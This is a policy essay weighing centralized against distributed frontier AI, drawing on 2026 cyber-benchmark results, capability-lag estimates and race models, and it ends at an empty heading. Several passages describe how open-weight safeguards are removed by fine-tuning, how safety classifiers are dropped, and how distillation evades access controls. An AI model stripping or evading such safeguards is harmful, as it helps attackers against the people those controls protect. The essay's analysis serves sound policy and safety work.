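# Centralized or distributed advanced AI: a choice with no robust option

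## What is the choice, and what would a robust option look like?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few organizations can build them, and people who worry about their effects disagree on whether control of them should be more concentrated or more widely spread. Some want the strongest systems kept in very few places under close supervision, because an assistant that helps a virologist can also help a terrorist and developers who fear a rival may rush past safety work. Others fear that a small group with sole control of such systems might become impossible to remove.

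In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes an axis of "control vs. distribution" on which a measure against one disaster can contribute to another. He expects neither extreme to end well. Frontier AI is more centralized when fewer independent actors build it, hold it or make decisions about it, and more distributed when more of them do.

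### Weights, compute and access

A finished AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers called weights. The model consists of layers of simple processing units, and the weights are the strengths of the connections between them. During training, the model works through a vast number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

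The need for compute, meaning the specialized chips and data centers that do this work, limits the number of developers. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished model file costs almost nothing, so a single developer can choose to serve a billion users itself or let many others hold independent copies.

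Under controlled access, people use a model only through its developer's service. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can then monitor usage, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or shut the model down. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of these powers over the downloaded copies. The new holder can train a copy further on examples they choose (fine-tuning), remove the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, connect it to other software and share the result. The same freedom lets a hospital run a model without sending patient records to anyone, or a university adapt one to a language that no large company supports.

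Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release "one-directional". A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual wrongdoers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

There are several levels of access between a fully private model and a public one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) starts its spectrum with systems that a company reserves for its own staff. Next come chat applications, then interfaces through which outside programmers send requests, then services that let customers fine-tune a model without holding its weights. Open-weight models follow, and then fully open models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. Most models that journalists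 call "open source" are not fully open, because users can run and modify them but could not rebuild them from scratch, even with the money.

### What "centralized" can mean

Centralization can refer to how many actors train frontier models, how many may use them, or how many make decisions about them. A proposal that reduces one of these numbers may leave another unchanged or increase it.

If one firm trained the world's only frontier model and sold it to every household, training would be completely centralized but use would be widely distributed. Now suppose ten firms each had their own model, but all needed the same ministry's permission before a training run and had to hand over whatever it demanded. A single authority would then decide the large questions, even though the number of firms would make the arrangement look distributed. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025)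 makes the related point that a government could centralize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, without nationalizing any company, and still get much the same result as if it had.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes an anonymous respondent's darker example, in which the three largest AI corporations gather a critical mass of data and sell it to the government for surveillance. Having three independent companies does not help citizens in this scenario.

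When a developer openly releases a frontier model's weights, anyone with adequate hardware can use the model and decide what to do with their own copy. But the few who can pay for training still decide whether a better model appears next year and whether its weights become public too.

### The arrangements under comparison

In a single project, one body does all frontier training within a country or alliance. The idea has drawn official interest in the United States. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A June 2026 amendment posted by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) requests an assessment of, among other things, the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" for AGI, including its chain of command and precautions against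 espionage. The request does not commit the government to building one.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how such a project might come about without a ban on private training. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would get the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. Private developers would then join, because the largest training runs would happen inside the partnership. The paper acknowledges that this would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and recommends oversight by Congress and the courts.

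The baseline is several firms with controlled access, which is roughly the situation in late 2026. A handful of companies train the strongest models and sell their use through services that they can monitor and shut off. Open-weight models also exist, but they trail the frontier by an interval called the capability lag. This lag has shortened considerably, and Tse and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for open-weight models that approach or match the frontier. The baseline is therefore already a mixture of controlled and open models. If the lag became short enough, the baseline would come close to the remaining option, open release at the frontier, in which developers routinely publish the weights of their most capable models.

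| Arrangement | Who trains | Who may use | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single project | One body within a country or alliance | Whomever the project or its government admits | The project's leaders and the government behind them |
| Several firms, controlled access (baseline) | A handful of firms | Customers and the public, through services that can refuse them | Each firm, within the law of its country |
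| Open release at the frontier | Those who can afford the compute | Anyone with the hardware to run a copy | Each holder over a copy; the developers over the next model |

The single project would be the only one within a country or alliance, but not necessarily in the world. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on this choice, covers only Western development. If every American laboratory merged into one, China would still have its own, so there would be at least two projects with strong reasons to watch each other.

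### The threats

Each worry about frontier AI needs a threat model, an account of who or what causes a catastrophe and by what steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole account, a distinction missing from much of the debate. For instance, proof that a model can explain a laboratory technique does not show that anyone could use the explanation to start an epidemic.

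Misuse means that people outside the developer use AI to cause large-scale harm. The usual examples are building a biological weapon and attacking the computer systems that run hospitals or power grids. Misuse can happen even when the AI works perfectly, because the harm comes from the people instructing it. The risk therefore depends mostly on who can get access to a capable model and what obstacles remain once they have it.

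In a loss of control, AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct, even if no malicious user is involved. The number of developers affects this risk through racing, in which developers cut safety work or avoid delays because they fear being overtaken. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can spend three months investigating strange behavior in a new model. If a competitor is only three weeks behind, the laboratory may lose the market during that investigation, or its government may believe that the delay would endanger national security.

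Power concentration means that a small group gains power that others can no longer check or remove. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a wider definition, which includes any AI-driven accumulation of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits. Inequality of that kind is serious, but voters and legislators can still tax a rich company or break it up. The narrower definition is limited to cases where they no longer can. It includes a government that escapes the control of its own courts and elections, so moving a project from private to public control does not by itself remove the threat.

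### A test for robustness

An option is robust if it lowers at least one risk relative to the baseline and raises none. If *r*ⱼ(*a*) is the level of risk *j* under option *a*, and *b* is the baseline, then *a* is robust when *r*ⱼ(*a*) ≤ *r*ⱼ(*b*) for every risk *j*, with strict inequality for at least one. Decision theorists call this relation dominance.

The test is attractive because it requires only the direction of each effect, not the probability of catastrophe or a way to weigh a pandemic against a dictatorship. But it is strict, because an option fails if it raises any risk even slightly, however much it reduces another. On the familiar view, a single project lowers the risks of misuse and racing but raises the risk of power concentration, and open release does roughly the opposite, so both would fail. Whether that view is right is an empirical question for each option and each risk.

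Some cells in the table will also need question marks. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their catalogue of open-weight risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. That is defensible for a catalogue, though Z.AI, which co-developed the framework, itself releases open models. But the table should list the effect on loss of control as unknown, because a lack of evidence does not justify writing "unchanged".

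Some measures do plausibly pass, such as cleaning indoor air. People with an airborne infection breathe out tiny particles that linger in a room, where others can inhale them. Filters trap the particles, and suitable ultraviolet light inactivates the pathogens in them. In a well-mixed room, the concentration settles at the rate at which people emit particles divided by the volume of air cleaned per hour, so doubling the cleaning halves the concentration. This is true whether the pathogen came from a bat or from a terrorist who used an open AI model or a stolen closed one.

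Compared with the baseline, a program of air cleaning lowers part of the misuse risk. It gives developers no new reason to race, and it is hard to see how a small group could use it to seize a country. But filters do nothing about cyberattacks or diseases that spread through water, and at close range people can breathe in a neighbor's cough before the filter cleans the air. A government might also feel so well protected that it grew careless about dangerous models, which would offset some of the benefit. Still, the case for air cleaning doesn't depend on knowing much about AI. Barak notes the same advantage in early detection of viruses, rapid-response vaccines and better protective equipment, all of which would also help in natural pandemics.

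Unlike air filters, some defensive measures can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI tools for finding software flaws can help an attacker exploit the flaws as readily as they help a defender repair them.

### Why people look for robust measures, and what the verdict depends on

Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities that matter, or even on the model that should produce them. The choice between one project and several looks like a case of this, so any calculation of expected harm would rest mostly on guesses. Forethought works through the consequences for racing, security and power, and concludes that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing Western development would be good or bad. Its best guess is that centralizing would be harmful because it would concentrate power, but it lists many ways this could be wrong.

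In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust to the extent that the argument for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, especially ways it could backfire that nobody has thought of yet. He separates the robustness of the goal from the robustness of the means. The goal of air cleaning, less airborne infection, is about as safe as a goal can be, and the remaining doubts are practical ones, such as whether anyone will change the filters. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a related but more elaborate technique, in which analysts test a plan under hundreds or thousands of different sets of assumptions and look for the conditions under which it does badly. A plan may do badly in some of those futures and still be worth choosing, whereas a plan that dominates the baseline must do at least as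 well as the baseline in all of them.

Whether an option is robust always depends partly on the baseline it is compared with, so the baseline is the first thing to check. Forethought observes that if power would concentrate heavily even with several projects, a single project adds less to the danger. Someone who expects the companies to merge anyway, or one of them to pull far ahead, will compare a planned single project with an unplanned one and may well prefer the planned one. Forethought does not regard centralization as inevitable. The baseline can also change permanently, because once frontier weights are public, access to those models can no longer be controlled.

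The result also depends on which threats are listed. Barak lists the three above and two more: a shift of world power toward authoritarian states, and a "hot mess", in which many lesser troubles combine into disaster. He thinks the hot mess is the most likely way for things to go badly, but nobody can fill in its column with confidence. Adding a column can make a passing option fail, as air cleaning would if the column were public spending, but it can't make an option pass if that option already raises a listed risk.

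Splitting a column can have the same effect. Barak believes that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, and he wants to spread capable systems among defenders. He is much less sure about biological weapons, and he accepts restrictions on what models will answer about them to buy time. If he is right, a broad limit on access could reduce biological misuse while leaving hospitals and small businesses easier to hack. That policy might count as an improvement in a table with one column for "misuse", but splitting the column into biological and cyber misuse would show a failure.

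The rows are harder to define. Forethought holds that good and bad versions of a single project differ more than single and multiple projects do in general. "Single project" can mean a monopoly run by a few people close to the president, or a body with market mechanisms and thorough checks on its power, and no one entry in the power column could be right for both. Finer descriptions help, since a carefully designed version might pass where a crude one fails, but they also make it easy to cheat. Anyone can describe a single project whose leaders respect every limit placed on them, and that row will pass because its author assumed the good behavior. Forethought asks what would concretely stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power, and a row must include an answer to count as an option.

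## Does keeping frontier AI in few hands reduce misuse?

The case for keeping frontier models in few hands is that developers who control access can act against misuse, for example by screening users and their requests, closing accounts, and fixing safeguards for everyone at once.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, combines these powers differently for two versions of one model. In Hendrix's *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (2026), the security executive Alex Stamos explains the difference. Because Fable 5 is public, Anthropic retrained it to refuse offensive hacking tasks and put a separate classifier in front of it. The classifier is a much simpler program that ends the connection if a request looks malicious. Stamos thinks its simplicity should make it harder to trick. Mythos 5 has the same base, but it will write an exploit (code that turns a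 software flaw into a working attack) for any user who asks. Anthropic therefore gives Mythos only to organizations it has vetted, as Baptista and Chen report.

None of these protections holds once the weights are released. The classifier is a separate program, so the new holder can leave it out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them, often easily, according to the UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer can publish a corrected version, but a criminal with a working copy of the old one has no reason to install it.

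Restricting access to frontier models can also keep out defenders, and slowing their work undoes some of the protection the restrictions provide. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling both models for every customer, including defenders. Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to relent. In a smaller case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, was investigating a breach involving OpenAI's own models. It tried to use leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the request, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

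Restricting access doesn't keep out every criminal either. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Anthropic has documented hackers and spies who used its models for much of the work of an intrusion. But Anthropic could notice them because their requests went through its service. Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, worries more about groups that run a capable model privately, where no developer is watching.

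### A restricted model and an open one

How much restricting access to a model reduces misuse depends on whether another developer builds and publishes an equally capable one. Two models from 2026 allow an unusually direct comparison.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) announced Anthropic's Mythos Preview on April 7 and described it as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026). A vulnerability remains dangerous after it is found, until someone writes a patch and users install it.

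On August 14 the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. During those two weeks, selected security partners could use the model, and Z.ai had much the same powers over it as Anthropic had over Mythos Preview. Z.ai published the weights before the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios reported that Z.ai had already acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were out.

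Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable build of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026).

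Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the 1.5-point gap. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the 410 attempts appear to be ten at each of 41 flaws, and repeated attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. This test therefore doesn't establish which model is better.

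The design of the benchmark also resembles a common kind of real attack. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then target anyone who hasn't updated. This complicates the figure of 10,000 vulnerabilities, because each repair protects the people who install it but can also help anyone with a capable model attack the people who don't.

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress too, and several groups have published overall scores.

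| Model | Who can use it | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone (open weights) | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone (open weights) | 32% | CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | The public, through a service | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, through a service | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone (open weights) | 54.4% | Z.ai, not independently verified |
| Mythos Preview | Selected defenders | 57.2% | CAISI |
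| Mythos 5 | Vetted organizations | 78.0% | Z.ai, not independently verified |

Small differences between these rows mean little, since results depend on the set-up. In an earlier run covered by The Decoder, Mythos Preview scored 9.90 out of 16, or about 62%, when testers occasionally nudged it along. CAISI also switched off some safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, so the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would help an attacker less than their scores suggest. Still, the results consistently show that GLM-5.3 roughly caught up with the restricted model of April, but by then Anthropic had a considerably stronger one.

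Other tests show a larger gap. Irregular, an AI security research firm, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated cyberattacks, each requiring many dependent steps. The model completed three of them at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on finding vulnerabilities in open-source code. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports, so some of the apparent discoveries may have come from memory. GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, but that doesn't show it is equally capable of breaking into a company.

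Nevertheless, in one of Anthropic's experiments, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown browser flaws and combined them into a working exploit with less than an hour of a researcher's attention over the course of a day. A smaller version needed 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing to build an exploit from flaws that were already public. Anthropic also found that people could bypass or remove GLM-5.3's safeguards with little loss of general ability, and Kumari notes that several developers had published modified versions within days of the launch.

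Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicize such findings. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that it sells closed models and is considering a stock market listing. Open-weight models are also taking some of its customers. The bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to Chinese open-weight models and reported that its coding costs fell by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. These incentives are a reason to discount Anthropic's choice of emphasis, and perhaps its finding that the same tricks failed against its own safeguarded models.

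The capability result is harder to dismiss because Z.ai's scores fit Anthropic's. Z.ai has a commercial reason to call GLM-5.3 powerful, but its interest in the debate about open release is opposed to Anthropic's. CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 itself and reported on September 17 that no earlier model with open weights had been as good at hacking, though it still trailed the American frontier by about four months. CAISI isn't neutral either, since it belongs to a government that competes with China, but it has no models to sell.

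### How long the delay lasts

Evaluators measure a capability lag by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open-weight model, then counting the months between their release dates. AISI did this for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. The models had five tries at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from work for a technically minded beginner to problems that call for a decade or more of experience.

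GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. AISI also tested it in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of 4 to 7 months. In the same kind of testing, the lag was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

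CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to the same February 2026 model that AISI had matched it to on short tasks, again a lag of four months. But in overall ability, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. Open-weight models may be catching up faster in hacking than in other fields. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks, so the lag in each field partly depends on what developers choose to train for.

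AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview. The jump was large, which was a reason to expect a longer wait. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks early comparisons understated the jump because many tests at the time were too easy to separate the best models. Even so, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in less than five months.

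Restriction protects users from an attacker with an equivalent open-weight model if defenders can find a flaw, write the patch and get users to install it before the lag ends. Four months can be long enough for a browser that updates itself within days, but is probably too short for a hospital scanner that a technician services once a year, even if defenders find the flaw on the first day.

The deadline also depends on the least restrictive capable developer. Outsiders can have a given ability without a gatekeeper as soon as one developer publishes weights that have it, however long the others hold back. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had kept their models private forever, attackers would still have had GLM-5.3 in August. Restrictions by only some developers therefore delay misuse but don't prevent it.

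Lawfare goes further and calls trying to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing their own and companies' systems. Lawfare may well be right that no particular ability can be kept from bad actors. But securing systems takes time, and a few months of restriction gives defenders some of that time. Lawfare's argument is strongest against a government that restricts models but leaves systems such as hospital scanners unpatched.

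### What the lack of traced harm shows

Responding to the alarm over GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026) that little serious harm had been traced to the model. This is a fair challenge, because if a freely available model gives criminals a power that was too dangerous for the public in April, people should be able to point to some of the resulting harm.

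How much six weeks without a serious attack traceable to GLM-5.3 proves depends on what someone had predicted. If they expected one such attack a month, and attacks happen independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none in six weeks is about 25%, so the result counts noticeably against their prediction.

The evidence weakens if investigators can't trace most attacks. A closed model's developer can search its records for a suspect's requests, but a group that runs GLM-5.3 on rented servers leaves no record with Z.ai. Victims can see the intrusion but not which software helped write it. If investigators could link only one attack in five to the model within six weeks, the chance of seeing none from a model that caused an attack every month would rise to about 76%. Finding none would then hardly distinguish that model from a harmless one.

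Six weeks without a catastrophe is even weaker evidence about rare disasters. If GLM-5.3's release raised the rate of catastrophic cyberattacks from one every 20 years to one every two years, six weeks would still pass without one 94% of the time, compared with 99% without the model. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should, after those six weeks, be about 51% confident that the model made no difference.

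Cybersecurity's history of failed predictions counts in Lambert's favor. Saxe is alarmed about open-weight models, but in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* he discusses why the "cyber Pearl Harbor" that people have predicted since the early 2000s never came. He also thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, because both use it to find flaws, but defenders can also use it to repair thousands of them and watch their networks. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, which is skeptical of warnings about existential risk from AI, agrees that security spending has kept losses from everyday attacks manageable. But it adds that markets are bad at pricing extreme events, and that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not insure against severe state-backed cyberattacks. The good record on everyday attacks is therefore weak evidence about severe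 ones.

There was also some reported misuse before GLM-5.3's weights became public. In August, researchers at the company Dream said that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. This shows that attackers use freely available AI, but not how much more damage it let them do.

Cost probably explains some of the lack of visible attacks. GLM-5.3 is free to download, but Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered copy at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. That rules out most amateurs, but it is less of an obstacle for a ransomware gang with money to rent servers, and no obstacle for a state. The observation Lambert relies on is therefore good evidence against an immediate wave of attacks by amateurs, but poor evidence about the groups able to do the most damage.

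### Biology is a different case

The lag figures above concern software, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities. A software exploit works as soon as somebody runs it, but a biological weapon requires laboratory work, which can fail even when a person follows correct instructions. However, a vaccine usually takes longer to develop and distribute than a software patch, so a delay of a few months allows less preparation if an AI model ever does supply the missing laboratory skill.

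A randomized trial reported in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices do biological laboratory work. The trial had 153 participants and found no significant benefit from the AI on its primary outcome. This is better evidence than a model's score on exam questions because it measures what people manage to do, and it counts against the claim that a chatbot can already turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

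A null result from a trial of this size does not rule out a moderate effect. If one in ten people would succeed without AI and two in ten with it, a trial that split 153 people evenly into two groups would fail to detect the difference more often than not. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and no comparable result exists for the models of 2026. A trial of novices also does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the laboratory skill and may lack only a piece of specialized knowledge.

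Open-weight developers have looser safeguards in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. The test scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so it measures the models' safeguards rather than how dangerous their answers are. The case for restricting access in biology rests mostly on how bad the outcome could be and on the possibility that newer models help more. That may be enough to justify caution, but there is much less evidence that restrictions have prevented any biological attack than that they have delayed access to hacking tools.

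### Theft, copying and developers elsewhere

A developer that wants to keep its model private can still have it stolen. Someone who steals the weights is as free of the developer's controls as someone who downloads an open-weight model, though theft usually spreads the ability less. A spy agency that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, so the theft may add one holder rather than thousands.

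Merging several AI projects into one would leave fewer places to break into, but it could also change how likely the remaining project is to be breached. Forethought argues that a single project could draw on more money and on the government's best security, but could also give foreign spies a stronger motive to attack, and to attack earlier, before the defenses are ready. Suppose three projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so merging would reduce the risk only if the combined project's chance of theft were lower than that.

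Merging projects reduces the number of security systems, but thieves can also get in through employees and buildings, and a large enough project could have more of these than the separate projects had together. Governments can also require strong security from several companies without merging them. Forethought finds the overall effect unclear. It expects a merger to do more against weaker thieves than against China, because extra security can stop a criminal group entirely but may only make a determined state try harder.

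A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing anything. In distillation, developers ask a strong model a very large number of questions and train their own model on the answers. The copy is imperfect. If the strong model refuses to discuss hacking, the rival's model learns little about hacking directly, but answers about ordinary programming can still make it a better programmer. A gatekeeper can limit the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns, though the rival can respond by spreading its requests over many accounts. Admitting only a few vetted customers makes distillation much harder, but a company that wants to serve the whole public can't do that.

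The largest gap is that other developers exist. Z.ai does not need the US government's permission to publish a model, and merging every American laboratory into one project would not have changed that. The merger could have delayed GLM-5.3 only indirectly, for instance if Z.ai had relied on copying American models and the merged project had been better at preventing this. Having fewer developers would make it easier to agree on a common rule, but the rule has to cover every developer close to the frontier, which now includes Chinese companies as well as American ones.

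In August, the Trump administration was reportedly considering ways to regulate open models. Any rule would come too late for the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded. Saxe expects states to further train open-weight models like this one into cyber weapons, which they could do on their own computers without permission.

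## Does having fewer developers reduce racing and loss of control?

Restricting who may use a model does not prevent it from causing harm while its own developer is running it. A company could keep its weights secret, turn away every suspicious customer and still lose control of a system it tested too hastily. People who want fewer developers hope that the remaining ones would take more time to test their systems, because no competitor would be close to overtaking them.

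### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this hope into a small mathematical model that researchers were still building on in 2026. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

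A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* sets how much capability matters. When *µ* is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

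Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If all of them choose the same *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε*/*µ*. Winning, compared with watching someone else win, is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it expects to gain *εse*/*µ*. But it also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

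*s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*)

This holds while *µ* is smaller than *en*. Above that, every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a hostile race in which skill matters little (*µ* = 1, *e* = 1) and a friendlier one in which it matters a lot (*µ* = 5, *e* = 0.5).

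| Capabilities each team knows | Hostile, 2 teams | Hostile, 5 teams | Friendlier, 2 teams | Friendlier, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams make the hostile race more dangerous whatever the teams know. In the friendlier race, they more than double the risk when every team's capability is public, but more than halve it when each team knows only its own. The risk falls in the second case because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. So even this model doesn't support the general claim that more developers mean more danger, although Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

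### Which assumptions produce the result

In the model, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow development, and complete safety (*s* = 1) removes all danger. A developer without rivals would therefore choose complete safety and never have a disaster. Real developers may not know how to make a powerful system completely safe, however slowly they work. If the best available methods left a 10% chance of disaster, a monopolist would face that risk too, but its monopoly would give it time to look for better methods.

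The teams also choose their precautions only once, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Real companies keep releasing models and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose a speed between zero and some maximum. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is past a safety threshold, which rises as safety research progresses. At intermediate levels of danger, joint racing and joint restraint are both stable, so the same two firms could end up doing either. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even safety research that could move almost as fast as the firms wouldn't rule out a race.

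The two approaches also differ on whether information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews work on two-firm races and reports that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The teams in the 2013 model cannot cooperate, so information can only increase the pressure to race. But a firm willing to match a rival's slowdown needs some way to see it. Which result applies to real companies depends on whether one company's restraint can lead another to hold back.

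### Merging firms but not rivals

Suppose a merger of American companies turns five developers, four American and one Chinese, into two national projects. In the no-information formula, risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, *e*, so two teams with *e* = 1 are as dangerous as five with *e* = 0.4. If the merger turned a commercial contest into one between states, the increase in enmity could therefore cancel the entire benefit of having fewer teams.

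Forethought accepts that a single Western project would reduce racing within the West, but expects the gain to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation might have restrained separate companies anyway. A 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some theoretical support for expecting a gain. In that model, splitting up an industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, so a merged project might spend a smaller share of its resources on going faster. But Forethought thinks a merger might still speed up Western development, because the companies would no longer duplicate each other's training runs and could combine their chips in a single run.

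That acceleration could make the race with China less intense, because a country with a larger lead can slow down later without falling behind. Suppose American companies would reach some dangerous level of capability in 24 months, and China in 30. Merging the companies' efforts might shorten the American timeline to 18 months. If China's timeline doesn't change, the American lead doubles from six months to a year, and the merged project can spend the extra six months studying systems that closely resemble the ones people are worried about.

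China might respond by merging its own developers and reaching the dangerous level in 24 months. The lead would then be six months again, but both countries would get there six months sooner, with less safety research done. Forethought also expects bureaucracy and lost innovation to slow a merged project, and suggests that China might try to hold it back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which is central to AI chip production. Even if the lead survived, the government might not use it to pause, because it would be politically awkward to stop just short of the goal after justifying the project as a way to beat China.

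Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would intensify the race between the US and China, though it acknowledges that China might not have enough computing power to respond. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial. Their lead in models is smaller, about four months in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. A country with fewer chips can still stay fairly close behind through distillation and published research.

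If the compute lead is what matters, the United States may not need a merger to be cautious. In *America First*, mtslive asks whether it could slow down on its own, given that the usual objection assumes China would overtake it. Slowing American models might also slow Chinese ones, to the extent that Chinese developers depend on copying them. A merger would add the most caution if the existing lead were too small to allow a delay and China did not respond. That combination seems unlikely, because a small lead gives China a realistic chance of winning and so a reason to try.

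### A lead can invite an attack

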